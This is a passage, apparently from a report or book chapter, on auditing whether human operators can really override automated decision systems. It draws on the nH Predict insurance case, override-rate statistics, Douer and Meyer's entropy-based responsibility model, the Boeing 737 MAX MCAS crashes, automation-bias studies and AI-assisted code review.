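The second pass covers practical authority, and permission settings are no help with it. The auditor needs recent cases in which an operator disagreed with the system, including cases where the operator gave up. Four kinds of evidence are useful:

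1. **Time.** How long does it take to accept a result, how long does it take to change one, and what work waits in the meantime?
2. **Targets.** Do appraisal forms, dashboards or bonuses reward agreement with the system, directly or through speed and cost?
3. **Justifications.** What must an operator write to disagree, and what must they write to agree?
4. **Consequences.** What happened to people who overrode the system repeatedly? Did managers question, retrain, move or dismiss them, and did the overrides stand?

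Requiring operators to give a reason for changing a decision can discourage careless changes and leave a record designers can learn from. But if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a page of text, a busy operator has an incentive to agree regardless of the case. Asking for a short reason for either choice, on a sample of cases, would make the comparison fairer.

The interviews should take place without managers present and include former staff. Current staff may be afraid to describe pressure, and those who resisted it most may have left.

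#### nH Predict: permission to disagree, with a target against it

nH Predict is a program that forecasts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. NaviHealth, the company behind it, managed this care for US insurers offering Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of public health insurance for older and disabled people. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints an investigation of the program by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT.

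The program compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with records of six million earlier patients, then predicts a discharge date. A NaviHealth case manager assembled the medical records, ran the program and decided whether to press for more care or recommend that payment stop. A physician employed as a medical reviewer made the final decision. Formally, both the case manager and the physician could disagree with the prediction.

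UnitedHealth Group bought NaviHealth in 2020. Former employees told Ross and Herman that managers then began to push back when staff tried to extend a stay beyond the predicted date, and asked whether people who did so repeatedly needed retraining. Staff also had to time their reviews so that patients could leave on that date. Internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. Former case managers said they could be disciplined and possibly fired if their patients' stays missed the target, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One of them, the occupational therapist Amber Lynch, said the company fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals.

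A 1% margin leaves almost no room for judgement. For a predicted stay of 20 days, it is less than five hours. The series' entry for the Online Journalism Awards, *Denied by AI*, describes the figure as an overall target, so longer and shorter stays might have balanced out. Even then, a case manager with five patients, each predicted to stay 20 days, could add only one day in total unless one of them left early.

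The physicians' final say did not necessarily restore the lost authority. In 2021, several employees complained that reviewers had cut off patients whom staff had marked as not ready to leave, including two who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". If the reviewer doesn't read the case manager's notes, the case manager's information never reaches the person with the authority to use it, and the patient may not benefit from either professional's judgement.

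Dolores Millam's case shows the possible consequences. She broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor ordered her to keep weight off it for at least six weeks. The program predicted a 15-day stay. UnitedHealthcare, her insurer, stopped paying a few days after the predicted date, when staff still had to move her with a lifting harness. She stayed for nearly three months and received a bill of almost $40,000. A judge later ruled that the insurer should pay for her treatment in full.

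NaviHealth disputes this account of the program's role. It said that nH Predict is a guide to help providers and families understand what care a patient may need, and that the company bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the member's plan. A senior clinical manager said the company trains reviewers to read every document in a case, and that it did not know of the complaints about antibiotics or the reviewer who skipped reports. Several former employees found the predictions useful and blamed the way managers applied them.

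The evidence for the target is stronger than the evidence for how widely managers enforced it. The target appears in internal documents, while the accounts of discipline come from a few former employees, most of them anonymous. The company's statement and the employees' accounts can both be true, because a program can officially be a guide while a performance target discourages employees from departing from it. An auditor who read only the coverage policy would not have noticed that pressure.

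In November 2023, patients' families filed a class action over the dispute, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. UnitedHealth has called the suit unjustified, according to *nH Predict*, an online encyclopedia entry on the program. The filing is not evidence of how much freedom the case managers had, and the ruling on Millam's bill decided only whether her care qualified for payment.

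The nuclear plant, the police system and the two offices differ too much to show how common these restrictions are, but the same questions are still useful in other settings. In a control room, the main obstacle to an override may be lack of time, whereas an office worker may have enough time but be deterred by the consequences of missing a target.

### What a low override rate means

Organisations sometimes point to a low override rate as evidence that a system works well. The rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of decisions the operator could have overridden. A low rate alone doesn't prove that the system works well, because the same figure can result from an accurate system, an operator who defers to the system, or an operator who is blocked from overriding it.

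Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and the operators override ten of them. The invented numbers below assume that every override corrects an error.

| | Accurate system | Deferential operators | Blocked operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Errors the operators recognise | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Overrides | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Errors that remain | 0 | 90 | 90 |

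The override rate is 1% in every column. An employer would achieve very little by loosening the override rule for the second column or giving a lecture on critical thinking for the third.

To find out whether the system is accurate, qualified people can decide a random sample of cases again without seeing its output. The sample must include cases where operators accepted the output, because any errors there would have gone unnoticed. Reviewers will sometimes disagree, so at least two should judge each case. Later events are not always a reliable substitute for this review. If a woman whom VioGén rated at high risk is not attacked again, the score may have been too high, or the protection may have worked.

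Separating deference from blockage requires the operators' own judgements. On a sample of cases, operators can write down their decision before seeing the system's, then record whether they still disagree afterwards. If they often catch an error on their own but agree with the system once they see its answer, they are probably deferring. If they still disagree but submit the system's answer anyway, something is probably stopping them from changing it, and the evidence from the second pass should help identify what. Operators who miss the error both times may lack information or skill.

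These private judgements should not count towards anyone's appraisal. A clerk who suspects that a manager will read them may copy the system's usual answer. An operator who disagrees with the system but cannot change its decision will then appear to defer to it.

Records of failed attempts to change a decision also help. Software usually logs completed overrides, but an operator may open the override screen and close it without making a change, ask a supervisor who refuses, or complain to a colleague. The NaviHealth employees' messages about patients on antibiotics, for example, show disagreement that would not appear in a count of successful changes.

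The auditor can also compare override rates between sites, or before and after a change in rules. If the rate halves in the month after managers introduce a target, and neither the software nor the mix of cases has changed, the target is the likely cause. Such comparisons are weaker when new training or a new software version arrives at the same time, which happens often.

Ross and Herman report that federal records show most denials of skilled nursing care are eventually overturned, which suggests that reviewers left some incorrect decisions in place. But the share of successful appeals cannot serve as the error rate for all decisions, because patients who appeal are not a random sample. Some have strong cases, but other patients with equally strong cases are too ill to appeal or never learn that they can.

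VioGén's rules do not let officers lower a score after an assessment, so the absence of downward overrides is no evidence of what officers think of the scores. Override rates should be calculated separately for each kind of change, such as raising or lowering a score, and should include only decisions that operators had the power to change. These rates do not measure whether overrides improve results.

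### The Human Authority Index

It would be convenient to reduce all this to one score. Chirgwin (2026), in *Human Authority in the Age of Intelligent Systems*, proposes one called the Human Authority Index, which covers three dimensions:

- **Decision Clarity:** whether people know their role, can understand what the system is doing, and know when and how to override it or refer a problem upwards.
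- **Cognitive Sustainability:** whether the mental demands stay within what operators can manage over time, and whether they keep their skills.
- **Psychosocial Safety:** whether operators feel that they have real influence and a worthwhile role, and can report errors or raise concerns without fear of blame.

The index combines these dimensions using weights that depend on the setting. Decision Clarity might carry more weight in an emergency service, and Cognitive Sustainability more in a monitoring job. An appendix adds a fourth dimension, Work Design, which concerns whether the organisation deliberately designed the job to support human authority. It divides the four dimensions into 14 scored items, worth 100 points in total.

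The breadth is useful because a permissions check would miss the case manager who fears dismissal, whereas an honest assessment of Psychosocial Safety should reveal the problem. Several of the scoring questions would also work well in an audit interview. One is whether a person can meaningfully override the output, and whether anyone has documented and tested how to do so.

The total is much harder to defend. Override capability is worth eight points, so a system that nobody could override might still score 92 by earning all the others. Those include the points for naming a person who owns the outcome, and that person would be in a double bind, responsible for a result they could not change. Chirgwin lets users adjust the weights, but giving override capability more weight would reduce the problem without removing it. It would be safer to require that a job allow overrides before adding up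 the other points, at least where an operator is responsible for the result.

There is also no evidence yet that a higher score means better decisions or fewer accidents. Chirgwin calls the index a conceptual model, drawn from theory and professional experience. The appendix describes the scoring instrument as already in use, but Chirgwin lists testing it and comparing its scores with safety outcomes as future work.

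The paper demonstrates its dimensions with two versions of an invented mine control room. In the bad one, operators face frequent false alarms, unclear limits on their authority and a culture of blame. In the good one, the screen shows why a truck has stopped and what the operator may do, and reports of near misses have risen by 34%, a figure that is also invented. The scenario helps explain what the dimensions mean but cannot test them, because the author decided how both versions would turn out.

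For now, the index is most useful as a list of questions. An auditor can ask operators and managers the questions separately and attach evidence to each answer, without calculating a total score. If a manager says staff are free to override decisions, but staff say that doing so counts against them under a target, the auditor learns more from that disagreement than from the average of their scores.

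## Measuring how much the operator affects the outcome

An operator can be free to change a decision and still make little difference to the results. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018; final journal version 2020), Douer and Meyer propose quantifying that difference by how well the system's output predicts the final decision. The operator has added nothing if the output alone is enough to predict every decision.

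Douer and Meyer's "responsibility" number measures causal responsibility, which is how much a person contributes to what happens. It doesn't measure whether the person should answer for the result, so "the operator's share" is a clearer name.

### Entropy and the operator's share

The calculation uses entropy, a measure from information theory of how uncertain a result is before anyone learns it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero, because there is nothing to find out. When each possible result has a probability p, the formula is:

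H = −Σ p log₂ p

The operator's share compares two entropies:

share = H(final decision, given the system's output) ÷ H(final decision)

The numerator is the uncertainty about the final decision that remains once the system's output is known, and the denominator is the total uncertainty about that decision. In the full model, "output" includes everything the automation did, from the data it collected to the action it selected. For a system that only gives a yes-or-no alert, the output is just the alert.

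A share of 0 means that the output completely determines the decision, and a share of 1 means that the output gives no information about it. Both values are easy to misread. An operator who reversed every output would have a share of 0, because the decision could still be predicted from the output. An operator who ignored the screen and decided by tossing a coin would have a share of 1.

### A worked example

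Suppose a benefits office uses a program that flags 20% of applications for a home visit and clears the rest. A clerk has the final word and reverses 2% of the program's outputs, whether they are flags or clearances. Out of 10,000 applications, the decisions look like this:

| | Clerk orders a visit | Clerk orders no visit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program flags | 1,960 | 40 | 2,000 |
| Program clears | 160 | 7,840 | 8,000 |
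| Total | 2,120 | 7,880 | 10,000 |

1. **Total uncertainty.** The clerk orders a visit in 21.2% of cases. The entropy is −0.212 log₂ 0.212 − 0.788 log₂ 0.788, or about 0.745 bits.
2. **Remaining uncertainty.** Once the program's output is known, the only open question is whether this is one of the 2% that the clerk reverses. The entropy is −0.02 log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 log₂ 0.98, or about 0.141 bits.
3. **Share.** 0.141 ÷ 0.745 is about 0.19.

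If the clerk reverses only 0.58% of outputs (58 applications in 10,000), the total uncertainty is about 0.729 bits and the remaining uncertainty is about 0.051 bits, so the share falls to about 0.07.

A clerk who changes only one decision in fifty can still have a share of 0.19 because entropy measures unpredictability, and a rare reversal that nobody can foresee adds a lot of it. The share does not mean that the clerk made 19% of the decisions or did 19% of the work. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted mathematics, argues more generally that such percentages have no stable meaning unless someone specifies what they measure.

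### Why the final word can count for little

The model's main result concerns an operator who decides every case with the help of a much better detector. Douer and Meyer describe each detector by its sensitivity, which is the distance, in standard deviations, between its average readings for the two kinds of case. A detector with a sensitivity of zero cannot tell the two kinds apart. They assume the operator knows how good the system is, weighs its output sensibly against other evidence, and considers each kind of mistake as serious as the system's designers did.

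Under those assumptions, the operator's share drops below 20% when the system is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. The operator still makes the final decision, but a sensible person will nearly always agree with a far better detector, so the system's output predicts the decision. When the two are equally sensitive, the operator's share is about 40–60% if both are good and 60–80% if both are poor, because a poor system gives the operator little reason to change their mind.

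The operator's share rises when the operator and the designers weigh mistakes differently. For example, a program might be tuned to avoid needless home visits, while the clerk worries more about missing a family in trouble. In Douer and Meyer's calculations, a large difference raised the share from under 10% to 40–50% for a system three times as sensitive as its operator.

These figures also assume that the operator and the system observe unrelated features of each case. A clerk who reads the same form as the program has less to add. According to *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), an assisted person's performance depends on two things, this overlap and how well the person uses the system's information. An employer who wants operators to contribute more should therefore give them evidence that the system lacks rather than another approval button.

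The model leaves out time, so it gives the operator the same share of influence on the outcome whether the system waits for approval before acting or acts unless someone objects. Anyone choosing between these designs needs other evidence.

### When a larger share meant worse decisions

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the model in two laboratory experiments. In the first, 60 students played quality-control inspectors. They judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green square showed the output of a classification system. The lengths of good and defective items overlapped, and the researchers varied the overlap to make the task harder for half the students. Each student completed 100 trials with a weak system and 100 with a strong one, and the researchers analysed the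 second 50 trials with each system.

| Student | System | Best share according to the model | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The weak students with the strong system had nearly four times the share they should have had. They overestimated their own ability and gave the system too little weight. The students and the system together had a sensitivity of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the system alone, so the students would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the coloured square. A second experiment with 30 students found almost the same share, 43%, under the same conditions.

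The students were judging rectangles for small rewards, and experienced operators may know their limits better. Still, the result is enough to rule out a high share as a target, because a manager who rewarded a high share would be encouraging the mistake the weak students made.

### Random reversals and correct ones

The formula does not measure whether a reversal was right. Suppose the benefits office's program is wrong in 5% of cases of each kind, or 500 of the 10,000. One clerk reverses 200 outputs at random, and another reverses 200 after reading the files and is right about 160 of them.

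| | Share | Correct reversals | Wrong reversals | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reversals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Random reversals | 0.19 | 10 | 190 | 680 |
| Careful reversals | 0.19 | 160 | 40 | 380 |

Other information-based scores have a similar weakness. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (2026) found that one score for the human contribution to AI-assisted writing gives too much credit for rare strings of text that a person could have copied.

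The remedy is to report the share together with the percentage of reversals that were correct, which is 5% for the random clerk and 80% for the careful one. Reviewers can estimate that percentage from a blind review of a sample of reversed cases. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, reversals help overall when more than half are correct.

When one kind of error is worse than the other, reversed flags and reversed clearances need separate accuracy figures, because a single percentage could make a cautious clerk look careless. Suppose missing a necessary visit is five times as bad as making a needless one. Reversing a flag then improves the outcome on average only if the clerk is right more than five times in six, while reversing a clearance does so if the clerk is right more than one time in six.

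Even together, these two numbers don't count the errors that the clerk left uncorrected, so reviewers also need to sample the cases where the clerk agreed, as with override rates.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measures quality more directly, by estimating how much of the useful information about a case each set of decisions captures. In one of its tests, AI predictions captured about 65% of the possible value and unaided people about 15%. People who saw the AI's predictions captured only 30%, so their influence on the decisions removed more than half of the value the AI captured alone.

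### What an average leaves out

The analyst has to assume stable conditions to calculate the share from records. Suppose the clerk reverses 4% of outputs for six months, then a new manager discourages reversals and the rate falls to zero. The share is about 0.32 in the first half of the year and 0 in the second. Pooling the records gives 2% reversals and a share of 0.19, which describes neither period. Douer and Meyer suggest repeating the calculation at different times to see whether the result settles. It also makes sense to start a new calculation after a software update or a change in targets.

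An overall figure can hide the clerk's effect on rare cases in the same way. Suppose all 58 reversals in the earlier example came from 116 applicants with irregular incomes, and the clerk reversed half of the flags and half of the clearances in that group. The clerk's share would be 1 for those applicants and 0 for everyone else, but the office would report 0.07 overall. If the program handles irregular incomes badly, those 58 reversals may be the main reason to employ the clerk.

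*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to an Israeli cheese factory. A sensor in each of 30 milk containers signals the control room when the container is empty, and the operator then presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports that a full container is empty. If the operator acts on this report, the detergent ruins the milk.

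Only 0.025% of the alerts are false. Operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a container was empty about 90% of the time, so even when an operator thinks a container is full, the alert has a 99.8% chance of being right. Flushing a full container costs 5,040 shekels on average, and walking over to check an empty one costs 750 shekels in lost production. The expected loss in this case is therefore about 11 shekels for flushing and roughly 748 for checking. The best policy is always to obey the alert, which makes the operator's share zero, although managers there still blamed the operator for spoiled milk.

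This policy is sound for the average alert, but it assumes that the operator's memory of the container is also average. Given the factory's costs, checking is worthwhile once the operator thinks there is about a 13% chance that the alert is false. A full container lasts around four hours, so an alert half an hour after filling is much more likely to be false than most. An operator who remembers filling that container may well be right to climb the ladder and check. The overall share of zero does not reflect this situation, the only one in which the operator's memory is useful.

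The average is therefore a poor basis for judging one incident, as its inventors recognise. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) offers two other measures for a single past decision. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person, and the other estimates how reasonable the action was given everything the person knew.

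In one example, one case in five is a real problem, and the system flags a case. The chance of a problem would be 72% based on the flag alone and 1% based on the operator's observation alone. Combining them gives 8%, much closer to the operator's figure, so the operator supplied about 79% of the information. The operator rejects the flag, and the problem turns out to be real, but the decision still gets the top score of 1 for reasonableness because rejecting the flag had the better expected result.

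Separating the quality of a decision from its outcome is useful, but the reasonableness score is technically flawed because it depends on the units in which the analyst states the costs and benefits. In the same example, accepting the flag scores almost 0. Dividing every cost and benefit by 100, as if converting cents to dollars, raises that score to about 0.85, although the choice is the same. An investigator would do better to report the expected results of each option directly. Reconstructing what the operator saw also requires good records.

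### Feeling in control

Asking operators how much control they have is much easier than measuring their effect on the outcome, but their answers can be a poor guide to what they contribute. The answers still matter for morale and for whether operators stay engaged.

In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) studied the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. Participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar. They were not told that a computer was correcting their errors. At 33% automation it removed a third of the cursor's distance from the centre, and at full automation the cursor followed the target whatever they did. Each of the two experiments had 30 adult participants, aged 18 to 31. Each person completed 36 trials, six at each setting, and after every trial rated their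 control over the cursor from 1 to 7.

People felt significantly more in control than when working unaided only at the 33% automation setting. Ratings at 66%, 80%, 85% and 90% did not differ significantly from unaided control, and those at 95% and full automation were lower. These comparisons support a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that the sense of agency rose with automation and began to decline once automation exceeded 90%. Even so, people whose computer was removing nine-tenths of their error felt about as much in control as people with no help.

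The 90% figure is for error correction in a joystick task, so it doesn't correspond to an operator's share of 0.10 and doesn't show how much of a job to automate. The participants also kept their hands on the joystick throughout. In an earlier flight-simulator study that Ueda and colleagues describe, the computer took over whole steps, such as choosing the new heading, and the pilots felt less in control as automation increased. An operator who types data into a form and waits for a decision is probably closer to those pilots.

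Hidden assistance may explain part of the joystick result, but Ueda and colleagues cite another experiment in which help made participants feel more in control even when they knew about it. The students who judged rectangles estimated their own contribution more accurately. Across the six combinations of student and system in the two experiments, their average ratings closely followed the measured share. A plausible explanation is that they could see the system's opinion as a separate coloured square and compare it with their own, whereas the joystick users saw only the blended result. Neither team tested this explanation.

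An employer can ask operators to estimate how often they change the system's decisions, then compare the estimates with the records. Some systems blend their corrections into the operator's actions. If operators of such a system greatly overestimate their contribution, displaying the corrections separately is an easy change to try.

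## Checking that operators have the information, time and skill to judge

Permission to reject a decision is of little use to operators who cannot tell when the decision is wrong. To judge it, they need information about the case and the system, time to use that information, and skills that have not faded. An organisation should check that operators have all three before it relies on them to catch errors.

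### What a supervisor needs to know

For each decision, a supervisor needs at least this much:

- the inputs the system used, including where each one came from and how old it is
- the system's current mode and what it will do next
- the system's known limits, such as the kinds of case it often gets wrong
- at least one source of information that does not depend on the same sensor, form or database as the decision

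Operators can have plenty of data and still lack the information, time and skill to judge. In process plants they often receive about 50 alarms an hour and see the plant as a long list of separate values. In *Data in context*, a review of psychological research relevant to production plants, Müller, Kessler and colleagues (2021) point out that much of this data is irrelevant, while facts that would help to explain it are missing. In their example, a machine that packages chocolate bars may stop because of settings in the moulding unit upstream, the shape of the bars or the packaging material, but its operator usually has no data from the earlier steps.

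Adding another screen may not help. The same review cites research in which people rated sources by quality but mostly used the ones that were easiest to reach. One test is to pick a decision the system has just made, ask the operator about each item on the list, and time the answers. If checking the age of an input means logging in to a second program, operators will probably skip it on a busy shift.

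### How a display can repeat a fault

Suppose the level sensor in a tank sticks at 60%. The controller leaves the valves alone because the level appears steady. The control-room screen shows 60%, the trend line is flat and the operator writes 60% in the shift log, while the tank slowly fills and overflows. The screen, the trend and the log all depend on one sensor, so they agree whatever the real level is.

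A second sensor that works on a different principle could reveal the fault, and so could someone looking through a sight glass. Simple arithmetic may be enough. If flow meters show 10 cubic metres an hour entering the tank and 8 leaving, the tank must be filling, so a flat level reading cannot be right. As Müller and colleagues note, physical laws rule out many combinations of values, and an operator who knows which values to compare can learn a lot from a few of them.

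In an office, the program and the clerk often rely on the same form. If someone mistypes an applicant's income, the program's score and the summary on the clerk's screen will both use the wrong figure. To catch the error, the clerk needs to see the payslip or call the applicant. Moving operators away from the work can remove such independent sources of information, as it did for the loader operators who could no longer hear their machines.

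A second checker also has to be independent of the first. Suppose a physician and a diagnostic program each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, 4% of errors get past both, but if they miss the same errors, 20% still do. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on physicians who use language models for second opinions, argues that the overlap in misses decides whether the second opinion makes patients safer. A hospital can measure this overlap by having the physician and the program judge the same cases separately.

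### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. All 346 people on board the two planes died. On both flights, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly, although the pilots had switches that could stop it.

Boeing had added the software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), because the aircraft's larger engines tended to raise the nose in some conditions. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how it worked. Two sensors measure the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but a high reading from just one could trigger MCAS. If the reading passed a threshold while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted,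 the software moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

Pilots could stop or reverse this movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. To end the cycle, pilots had to use two cutout switches that disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor. These switches were part of the standard checklist for a runaway stabiliser, a familiar fault in which the motor runs when it should not.

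Before the first crash, pilots had the checklist but no explanation of MCAS. Neither the aircraft's flight manual nor crew training mentioned it, according to a statement by Soerjanto Tjahjono, the head of Indonesia's investigating committee, in HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, adds that Boeing rejected an indicator light for MCAS. In a passage reprinted in Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed "culture of concealment" in 737 MAX design, report says*, the staff also found that Boeing had not disclosed that another alert, meant to warn pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed, did not work on most of the fleet.

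The Lion Air crew therefore did not know that the software existed, that it depended on one sensor, or that it would act again after five seconds. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that speed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the flight deck. The sensor fault caused all of these warnings, but nothing on the flight deck identified it as the cause.

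The first officer asked an air traffic controller what altitude and speed the radar display showed. This check was only partly independent, because a controller's screen normally shows the altitude that the aircraft transmits.

The same aircraft had flown with the same sensor fault the day before, when the crew had help from another pilot on the flight deck. The captain moved the switches to cutout, moved them back, saw the problem return almost at once, and cut the motor out again. This isolated the cause, and the crew finished the flight by trimming the aircraft manually. The captain recorded the speed and altitude alerts in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches. The next crew countered the software more than 20 times in about six minutes without using the switches.

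By the time of the Ethiopian flight, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had described the repeated nose-down movements in a directive and told crews to leave the switches in cutout. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and apparently used them. But the stabiliser was still set nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder shows brief electric adjustments, which would have required the motor to be reconnected. MCAS acted again five seconds later. By then, the crew needed time and physical strength to recover, as well as knowledge of the procedure.

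Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within four seconds, in line with FAA guidance. An international panel of aviation authorities later found no studies to support that guidance. In a 2012 simulator session, one Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to reach the cutout switches and judged the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that anyone at Boeing had told the FAA.

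In Boeing's later safety tests, engineers made the simulated stabiliser move as MCAS would, but they did not simulate the sensor failure that would trigger MCAS. The test pilots therefore did not face the shaking column or the alerts about speed and altitude. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect a pilot's response.

The Indonesian investigators criticised maintenance and the crew as well as the missing information, and there were allegations of poor maintenance at both airlines. But the two Lion Air flights had the same fault and the same switches, so it is hard to argue that having the switches was enough. To test whether operators can recover from a fault, a plant or hospital should simulate the fault with every false reading and alarm it causes.

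### Automation bias and a failing diagnostic system

Even with good information, people may accept a system's output without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) reports that in earlier studies of mammograms, experienced physicians failed to overrule incorrect computer advice in 33% to 48% of cases. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Straits Times column, describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. Müller and colleagues cite process-control research in which operators were particularly likely to skip cross-checks when automation was high.

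The danger is that an operator gets used to agreeing with an accurate system and continues after it has become unreliable.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 people they describe as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from what they understood to be an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but had set its recommendations by hand so that 90% were correct in the first ten cases, 60% in the second ten, 50% in the third ten and none in the last ten. In those last ten cases, the picture of the heart sound also came from a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

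The participants' accuracy fell from about 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They did worse than the AI alone while it was reliable, and worse than unaided people once it became unreliable. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed the decline.

Half the participants had to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation and could then revise their answer. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, because it makes people think about a case for themselves. It did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, this group scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Anyone who switched to agree with the AI in that block gave up a correct answer. The group's initial answers had not become significantly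 less accurate, so the later recordings were probably no harder.

The researchers tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. In the group that judged first, confidence did drop earlier than trust. But over the whole experiment, average confidence and trust both fell by about a third of a point on a five-point scale, so this explanation needs more evidence.

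The study has other limits. Only 11 participants were experienced physicians. They worked in a quiet room, without patients or other clinical information. The AI's reliability always fell in the same order and much further than it usually would in a clinic. The mismatched pictures appeared only when the AI was always wrong, so the effect of the pictures cannot be separated from the effect of the errors. The result is a good reason not to assume physicians will notice a failing system, but the percentages should not be applied to other clinics or to offices.

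Other evidence on having people judge before they see the AI's answer is mixed. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reported that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians and laypeople deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation first. But *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites an earlier trial in which cognitive forcing did not reduce diagnostic errors by medical students. Recording an operator's own answer first is still useful in an authority audit, but it is too unreliable to be the main safeguard.

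The heart-sound results also suggest that a hospital could detect AI failures that individual physicians miss by tracking how often its physicians as a group disagree with the AI. In the first block, participants disagreed with the AI in at most 29% of cases, even if none of their errors coincided with the AI's. In the last block, every correct answer was an override, so they rejected its recommendation 58% of the time. Schlicker and colleagues similarly suggest that hospitals and developers monitor many cases for malfunctions, since they may be better placed to detect them than a physician treating one patient at a time.

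### Whether there is time to check

Suppose one operator must approve 300 decisions in a 450-minute shift, which leaves 1.5 minutes for each. If a proper check takes 6 minutes, the operator can check 75 decisions and must approve the other 225 unchecked. If 2% of the decisions are wrong, the shift contains 6 errors. If the 75 are chosen at random, they will contain 1.5 errors on average, and an operator who detects 80% of the errors in checked decisions will catch about 1.2.

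The calculation for a random selection of cases is:

errors caught = (minutes available ÷ minutes per check) × error rate × detection rate

The formula does not include the number of decisions. Once the operator has no spare time, extra decisions only add errors that nobody catches. The table shows this and two ways to improve the result.

| | Cases checked | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
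| 300 decisions, one operator | 75 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| 600 decisions, one operator | 75 | 1.2 | 10.8 |
| 300 decisions, four operators | 300 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| 300 decisions, one operator, with 4 of the 6 errors among the cases selected | 75 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

Selecting cases well is cheaper than hiring three more people, but it requires a way to tell which cases are risky. The system's confidence is a weak guide if the bad data that caused an error also raised that confidence. Unusual inputs, missing documents and disagreement with an independent source are better reasons to select a case.

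The operator could instead spend 1.5 minutes on every case. That would be better if a look that quick detected more than 20% of errors, because 20% of 6 is also 1.2. It might well do so where errors are obvious, such as a misplaced decimal point, but is less likely to when the operator has to read a medical history.

These results depend heavily on the detection rate, which organisations seldom know. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, a commentary on the heart-sound study, Neely (2026) suggests planting known errors among the cases and measuring how many the reviewers catch. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors (80%), their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Someone must also remove the planted errors before they affect a real patient or applicant.

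An operator who accepts 225 decisions unchecked in this example has run out of time, which is not the same as automation bias.

### Code review at a firm that used AI heavily

At one software company, output grew faster than the capacity to check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they become part of the product. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed changes per engineer within a year. The company nearly reached it by April 2026, when AI had written about 90% of the changes.

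The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. Much of the checking moved from people to software.

| Share of code changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

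The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. This fits the time arithmetic if reviewers can do only a fixed amount of careful review. But an approval without a comment does not prove that the reviewer skipped the work, since someone can read a change carefully and find nothing to say.

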